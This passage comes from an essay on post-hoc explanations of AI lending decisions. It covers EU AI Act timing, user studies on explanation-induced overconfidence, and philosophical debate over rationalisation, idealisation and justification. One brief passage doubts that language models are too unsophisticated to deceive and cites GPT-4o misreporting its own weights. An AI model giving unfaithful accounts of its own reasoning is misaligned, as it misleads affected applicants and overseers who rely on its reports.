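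The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but an amending law published on 24 July 2026 postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not list Article 86 among the exceptions, so formally this right has applied since 2 August. But it covers only systems classified as high-risk, and the classification rules for the uses in question apply only from 2 December 2027, so the right will probably have little practical effect before then.

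Under the amending law, whose official text is on EUR-Lex, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private bank that installs its network in 2027 and never significantly changes the design might therefore never have to give applicants an explanation under Article 86, though it would still have duties under the GDPR.

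None of these American and European rules prescribes a single method, so whoever controls the explanation can choose a flattering one.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Lawmakers want people to be able to challenge bad decisions. Experiments can test the related ability to notice, after seeing an explanation, that a model is wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three such studies. The first two used visual puzzles in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern.

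In the first study, adding an explanation to a model's answer raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. The 27 participants answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the model's answer, and after also seeing an explanation, which was either a text by a language model or an occlusion map of the puzzle. Average accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% with the model's answer and 48.8% with the explanation as well. Confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.66 alone, 3.61 with the answer and 3.81 with the explanation.

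The second study divided 100 people into five groups. One group worked alone and got 24.6% of the puzzles right. The other four saw a model's answers, six right and four wrong for each person, either without comment or with one kind of support. All four did much better, getting between 53.5% and 60.5% right, and the differences among them were not significant.

Cohen and colleagues also measured error recovery, the share of the model's wrong answers that people replaced with the right one. It was 16.2% for people who saw a language model's explanation and 37.5% for people who saw the probability the model gave to each option. With 20 people in each group and four wrong answers per person, those rates are 13 and 30 recoveries out of 80. A test across all four groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = .055).

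Another reason for caution is that the two groups had different errors to catch, because the explanations came with answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities with answers from DCNet, a network built for such puzzles. Probabilities can also help in a way that has little to do with judging the model, because they show the runner-up, which may well be right if the favourite option is wrong. And people who saw explanations accepted more of the correct answers, 84.2% against 75.8%. Combining the acceptance and recovery rates gives overall accuracies of about 57% with explanations and 60.5% with probabilities, which are much closer than the recovery rates alone.

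The third study used logic questions from the LSAT, and its result was the opposite. Eighty people answered ten questions each, with ChatGPT-5 again right on six and wrong on four:

| What people saw with the model's answer | Accepted correct answers | Recovered from wrong ones | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
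| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the people who saw the model's explanations were more accurate than the model, which scored 60%, and their advantage over each of the other groups was statistically significant. The evidence on error recovery is less certain, because the paper prints identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy, and one set is probably a copying mistake. Even the best group corrected no more than half of the model's errors.

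The type of task may explain the contrast with the puzzles. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of a written argument against the text and perhaps notice where it fails. A description of shapes in a grid is harder to check. But this difference wouldn't explain why the experts' arguments helped less than the model's, and the studies also used different models.

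A sound argument for an answer helps the reader even if it is not faithful to how the model reached that answer. Kühn and Birk defend explanations for lathe plans on these grounds. A refusal letter, however, tells the applicant that debt was the reason for the decision, and the applicant has no passage to check that claim against.

### Whether explanations help people predict a model

An applicant who wants to know what would change the decision has to predict what the bank's model would output for a different application. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests a similar skill with language models. Twenty-eight people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without its explanation of an earlier answer and then with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Across seven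 types of follow-up question, the change in accuracy ranged from −2 to +6 percentage points.

The form of the explanations may be part of the reason. In Hong and Roth's experiment, a language model made the predictions, and quoted evidence helped it far more than evidence rewritten as smooth prose. GPT-4's explanations of itself were closer to the smooth prose.

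## Whether an account that computes differently can still explain

The rationalisation objection holds that no account produced by a separate procedure can explain a network's decision, however well that procedure works. In a 2021 article on health care, Boris Babic and three colleagues called post-hoc explanations "fool's gold" that gives people only an "ersatz understanding" of the model. According to *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), other critics think such explanations are designed to stop users from asking critical questions.

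### The objection in premises

The philosopher Will Fleisher turns the objection into an explicit argument. As Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, presents it, there are three premises:

1. The explanation does not compute the same function as the model.
2. The explanation sometimes disagrees with the model.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably gives no significant understanding of the model.

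It follows that post-hoc explanations give no significant understanding. Fleisher chose this conclusion over the stronger claim that the understanding is fake because it is easier to defend and, if true, would still mean that the methods are inadequate for their purpose.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises. They hold for most explanations of large networks, but both are false for SHAP's explanation of the "additive" loan network, because SHAP's formula, 3L + 3D + 2A, is the same one the network uses.

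The third premise is the one Fleisher rejects, and the other two loan networks give a reason to doubt it. When LIME weights all variants equally, its surrogate models are:

- "Both needed": −1.5 + 3L + 3D + 2A
- "Either suffices": 1.5 + 3L + 3D + 2A

Neither surrogate contains the network's hidden unit, and both get our applicant's score wrong. But the bank refuses anyone who scores above 4, and by that rule each surrogate gives the right decision for all eight possible applicants. A loan officer with either surrogate could answer every question about who gets a loan.

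The applicant, however, sees only the top factors, which come from the slopes. These are 3, 3 and 2 for both networks. The two surrogates differ only in the constant, −1.5 or 1.5, which the letter omits. In this case the list of factors does not explain the decisions well, even though the surrogate it comes from does.

### Fleisher's comparison with the ideal gas law

A straight-line surrogate will rarely match every decision of a real network, so Fleisher needs a more general reply. It starts from the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure P and volume V to its amount n and temperature T through a constant R. The law treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract each other. No real molecules are like this, and the more accurate van der Waals equation corrects for it. Students who learn the ideal gas law still come to understand something about why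 gases behave as they do.

Philosophers of science call such a deliberate falsehood an idealisation. Fleisher argues that LIME idealises a network by representing it as a weighted sum, and that this has three of the benefits of idealisation in science.

The first is simplicity, although Fleisher concedes that this proves little alone, because it is easy to invent a simple model that is false. The second is that an idealisation can show what makes no difference. The gas law sets the attraction between molecules to zero, from which a physicist can infer that the attraction hardly matters under the conditions in question. We can do the same with the change of address in "both needed". It adds 2 points to the score but never changes a decision, so an account that leaves it out misstates the score but shows that the change of address doesn't affect who gets a loan.

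The third benefit is focus, which can mean leaving out things that do make a difference. Fleisher's example is vampire bats, which share blood with bats that have failed to feed. To explain how this habit could evolve, biologists use a model that assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction. Both assumptions are badly wrong for bats, but they remove the effects of chance and make it easier to see how sharing benefits the bats in the long run. LIME similarly leaves out what would happen if the inputs changed drastically. Fleisher thinks this suits loan applicants, who are more likely to manage a small rise in income than a complete change in their debts.

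This focus can fail by Fleisher's own standard. In "either suffices", when LIME gives much more weight to variants close to the applicant, it ranks the change of address first, although the address also never changes a decision in that network. LIME therefore flags the two factors that matter as less important than one that doesn't.

Fleisher acknowledges that current methods often give conflicting explanations, that people can manipulate them, and that successful uses may be rare. But Fleisher concludes that there is no objection in principle to these explanations, and that we should judge them as we judge scientific models, by their predictions and explanatory power. This seems right, but it means each explanation still has to be shown to meet that standard.

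### What separates an idealisation from a deception

The ideal gas law and a misleading refusal letter both contain falsehoods, so we need another way to tell them apart. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, contrasts the gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The model was meant partly to show where pollution came from, but this assumption, which was later dropped, put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms.

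On the theory Sullivan applies, an idealisation may distort only what makes no difference to the result. It must also suit the purpose of the explanation, and users must understand its limits. Sullivan offers several tests of the first condition, including these two:

- **Map:** the explanation gives the same output as the model for every input.
- **Elimination:** if we remove any of the factors that the explanation treats as irrelevant, the model's decision stays the same.

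A weaker version of either test need only hold with a certain probability. Sullivan thinks that this may be enough for finding faults in a model, but that people who ask about a decision usually want the actual reason rather than the most probable one.

The list "income and debt" passes the elimination test for our applicant in all three loan networks. It omits only the address, and without the change of address the score is 6, which is still a refusal. We can't apply the map test until somebody says how the two factors combine, because a list does not give an output. The networks' complete rules are short enough to compare with it:

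| | Both needed | Additive | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is refused | Anyone with low income and high debt | Anyone with at least two of the three factors | Anyone with low income or high debt |
| Were income and debt enough for this refusal? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can every applicant ignore the address? | Yes | No | Yes |

The list is therefore a fair summary for an applicant who wants to know whether income and debt were enough to cause the refusal, or whether correcting both would help, which it would in all three networks. It misleads an applicant who takes it to mean that correcting either one would be enough, unless the bank uses "both needed". In "additive", the list can omit the address and still explain this refusal, but the omission makes it harmful as advice, because an applicant who raises only their income will still be refused for the debt and the move.

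Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) draws a similar standard from everyday explanations. A driver can truthfully say that the engine died because they forgot to press the clutch, without describing the engine. Leaving out details is a fault only when it changes what somebody should do to get a different result. By that standard, the bank could fix its letter by adding a sentence about how the factors combine.

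Sullivan finds that LIME and SHAP may fail all of these conditions. In one comparison of explanation methods, the best method agreed with the model about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. Sullivan suspects that even 80% is too low for a claim about causes. Most loan applicants also don't know that their letter simplifies anything, whereas physicists know roughly when the gas law breaks down. An explanation can mislead applicants without anyone intending it. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, traces deceptive explanations to technical limits, human biases and organisations' priorities as well as to malice.

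Explanations that state what would have changed the decision have the same problem. Their defenders point out that such statements come from the model itself and so can't be false. Sullivan replies that somebody still has to choose which ones to report. In "additive", "correct your income and your debt" and "correct your income and your address" are both true, but an applicant who is given only the first may not realise there is another option.

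### Oh's defence and its conditions

Scientists often use post-hoc explanations to learn about the world, and only incidentally about the model. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends this use. Oh distinguishes three functions: the natural phenomenon f, the trained model h that approximates f, and the explanation p that approximates h. Critics mostly ask how well p matches h, but Oh thinks that in science it matters more what p can teach us about f.

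Oh calls the standard "bounded factivity", meaning truth within stated limits. An explanation meets it if:

- it acknowledges where it simplifies and where it applies
- it leads to predictions that somebody can test
- researchers check those predictions against evidence and fit them into what is already known

In a study of type 2 diabetes, for example, Klein and colleagues trained networks on images of pancreas tissue. Researchers had traditionally concentrated on beta cells, which produce insulin. The explanations of the best network instead highlighted two other kinds of cell, as well as nerve structures and fat cells. The team then measured the tissue directly and found that the clusters containing beta cells lay significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes, after allowing for age, sex and body mass index.

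The measurement is good evidence about the pancreas, but it does not show that the explanation was faithful to the network. An unfaithful explanation can suggest a true hypothesis, and its source matters little if a scientist tests the hypothesis separately. A faithful explanation can also suggest a false hypothesis. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) points out that even a reliable model with a faithful explanation may not reach its results by the process that produces the phenomenon.

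Oh also argues that a readable model is only an approximation of the world, so accepting readable models while rejecting approximate explanations is inconsistent. But a post-hoc explanation adds a second approximation. If a model is right about 90% of cases and its explanation matches its output on 90%, the explanation could be right about as few as 80%. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, makes the more modest point that science done entirely by people also involves some uncertainty about its conclusions.

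This defence is hard to apply to the loan. The applicant is asking about h, the bank's network, and measuring borrowers in general won't answer that. The equivalent check would be to run the network again with the stated reasons corrected, which the bank can do but the applicant can't. Oh's paper covers only models used for scientific discovery and relies on a single case study, and Oh acknowledges that it gives no way to measure whether an explanation's limits are adequate.

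### People also invent reasons

Another defence of post-hoc explanation is that people also explain their decisions after making them, as Norvig said when proposing a second system to explain the first. Some evidence for this comes from patients whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient two pictures at once. The left half of the brain, which controlled speech, saw a chicken's claw, and the right half saw a snowy scene. Asked to choose related pictures, the patient pointed to a chicken with one hand and a shovel with the other, then explained that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

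The speaking half of the brain had not seen the snow, but it knew that the hand had chosen the shovel. It was in much the same position as a text generator that has to supply reasons for a verdict it is given.

Healthy people make similar mistakes. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected them. In another experiment, people judged a job applicant from a file and then said how certain facts had influenced them. Their accounts mostly differed from the measured effects but matched the guesses of people who had not seen the file. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often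 explain their own choices using general ideas about what would be a sensible cause.

In more recent experiments on "choice blindness", participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter then secretly swapped the photographs and asked participants to explain their choice. Most did not notice the swap and gave sincere reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

### The double-standard argument

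Some argue that it is unfair to demand a full causal account from machines when we do not demand one from people. Zerilli (2022) gives a careful version of this argument in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, holding that a machine that takes over a human office should normally answer to the same standards as a person in that office. When a council bans tall buildings, we ask for the two or three considerations that persuaded most councillors, not for an account of what happened in their brains. On this view, a short account of a machine's decision in terms of goals and beliefs can also be enough, even if it does not describe the internal process.

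Zerilli adds the condition that the account must let people predict the system's behaviour at least as well as human reasons predict human behaviour. A reason invented to please the applicant would fail this test of behavioural faithfulness. But Zerilli concedes that it may be impossible to measure how faithful human reasons are, which makes the standard hard to apply. Zerilli sees no basis for thinking that machines would do worse, partly because they are not sophisticated enough to deceive, but that assumption is doubtful for current language models. In the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, GPT-4o also reported its own weights less accurately than people did in the best cited result, even after training.

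Peters (2022) replies in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that giving a reason changes what a person does next. A recruiter who says "I rejected this applicant for lack of experience" takes on a commitment. If the recruiter then hires somebody equally inexperienced, colleagues will object, so the recruiter has an incentive to make the stated reason true in future. Follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiments support this. Participants who had defended the face they had not chosen tended to choose it when they saw the pair again. In a similar study of political opinions, the change persisted a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

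An ordinary explanation program has no such effect on the network. If it attributes a prediction of reoffending to a prisoner's age when the network used ethnicity, the explanation will stay wrong until a person notices and corrects it. Peters thinks that forcing a network to follow its explanations would sacrifice the accuracy that made it worth using, though Lobet and Chiaromonte report no such loss for their PiNets, which compute predictions from their explanations.

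Peters' reply is stronger for future applicants than for the one who was refused. If a loan officer refuses somebody out of prejudice but cites their debt as the reason, that explanation remains false even if the officer applies a strict debt limit from then on. Peters also notes that people are seldom accused of inconsistency, and infers that they usually act in line with the reasons they give. But inconsistency can go unnoticed, as with the judge who cited a lack of remorse only when sentencing Black defendants.

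Peters cites the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, who argues that courts and other institutions subject human decisions to rules and checks that can also compensate for individuals' limited self-knowledge. A tribunal can question a loan officer under oath, compare the answers with other files and discipline the officer for lying. Nobody can discipline a network, so the people who built it or chose to use it have to take responsibility, but they may not know why it refused the loan.

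Holding people and machines to the same standard does not settle how high that standard should be. If people's reasons are unreliable, we could conclude that both need more checking. We already have appeals and audits because human judgement fails, and a bank could not excuse a faulty network by pointing out that its loan officers were also biased. A network may also repeat the same mistake on every application, whereas different officers make different mistakes.

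A network is also easier to test than a human mind. Oh notes that we can examine an AI system's internal states systematically, which we can't do with a mind, and counts this in favour of post-hoc methods. A bank can resubmit the same application to a network a thousand times with one fact changed, and the earlier versions won't affect its decision. This ease of testing also weakens the excuse for leaving post-hoc explanations unchecked.

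### Justification in place of explanation

Babic and Cohen, who had criticised post-hoc explanations as insincere, propose an alternative with the philosopher Julian Savulescu in *Justifiability and AI* (2026). They argue that people affected by an automated decision are owed a justification, meaning good moral reasons for the decision, whether or not those reasons caused it. They still favour readable models where possible, but doubt that anyone can build them for images, text or health records. They think we can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it.

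They argue first that trust and understanding are separate. Doctors prescribe paracetamol although nobody fully understands how it works, because it has been through trials and regulators have approved it. Conversely, we would not trust a perfectly transparent system for allocating organs if we could see that it penalised patients who drive red sports cars. But the comparison with medicine supports lenders less well, because a drug trial measures what happens to patients with and without the drug, while a bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid the loan.

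Their main model for justification is the appeal court. An appeal judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and does not try to discover private motives. They then imagine Tom, a patient placed low in a queue for kidneys. A justification would compare Tom's need and chances of survival with those of other patients, and would rule out any role for race. If the queue put 50 older, sicker white patients ahead of 50 younger, healthier Black patients, Tom's place would be hard to justify whatever the algorithm had computed.

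Unlike LIME or SHAP, this process is not automatic. Babic and colleagues want people to do the moral reasoning and to examine the pattern of outcomes as well as single cases. In one example, a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first and then finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as white ones. The rule may stand if the white patients really are sicker, but it may not if the hospital's tests miss illness in Black patients. The hospital has to find out why the pattern arose, so even this justification depends on some explanation of how the system behaves.

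### Whether an open justification is still a rationalisation

A justification offered after the fact can fully meet the definition of a rationalisation, since it defends a decision without reporting what caused it. But the objection to rationalisations is that people mistake them for the cause. A bank could avoid this by writing: "Our system refused your application, and we can't say which facts it relied on. A loan officer has checked your application against our lending rules and found that your debts exceed our limit." The bank would then be telling the truth without claiming to describe the network. If it wrote "We refused your application because of your debts", it would be claiming that the debts caused the network's decision.

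An officer can word a reason honestly without having followed an honest process, because with enough rules to choose from, they could find something wrong with almost any application. Babic and colleagues accept that people can produce false justifications, or use them to placate those who have lost out, but answer that a stated reason at least gives others something to challenge. That works only if the bank applies the same debt limit to the people it approves, and if the officer can reverse a refusal that the rules don't support, instead of justifying every refusal as the text generator does.

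The appeal court is an imperfect model for the same reason. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that evidence of a bribe would matter to an appeal judge even if the written reasons were sound. Motives matter once there is reason to suspect them, and an applicant who thinks the network reacted to their ethnicity suspects something similar.

Fleisher fundamentally disagrees with the proposal. If a bank tells an applicant that their income was too low, Fleisher thinks this justifies the refusal only if low income caused it. On that view, the loan officer's check might justify a new refusal, but not the one the network made.

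A justification also does not tell the applicant what to do next, which was Babic and Cohen's own objection to Hadfield. Under "either suffices", an applicant who pays down the debt named in the letter will be refused again because of their income, and the bank will need a new justification. American lenders also could not rely on such a letter alone, because Regulation B requires reasons that describe factors they actually considered.
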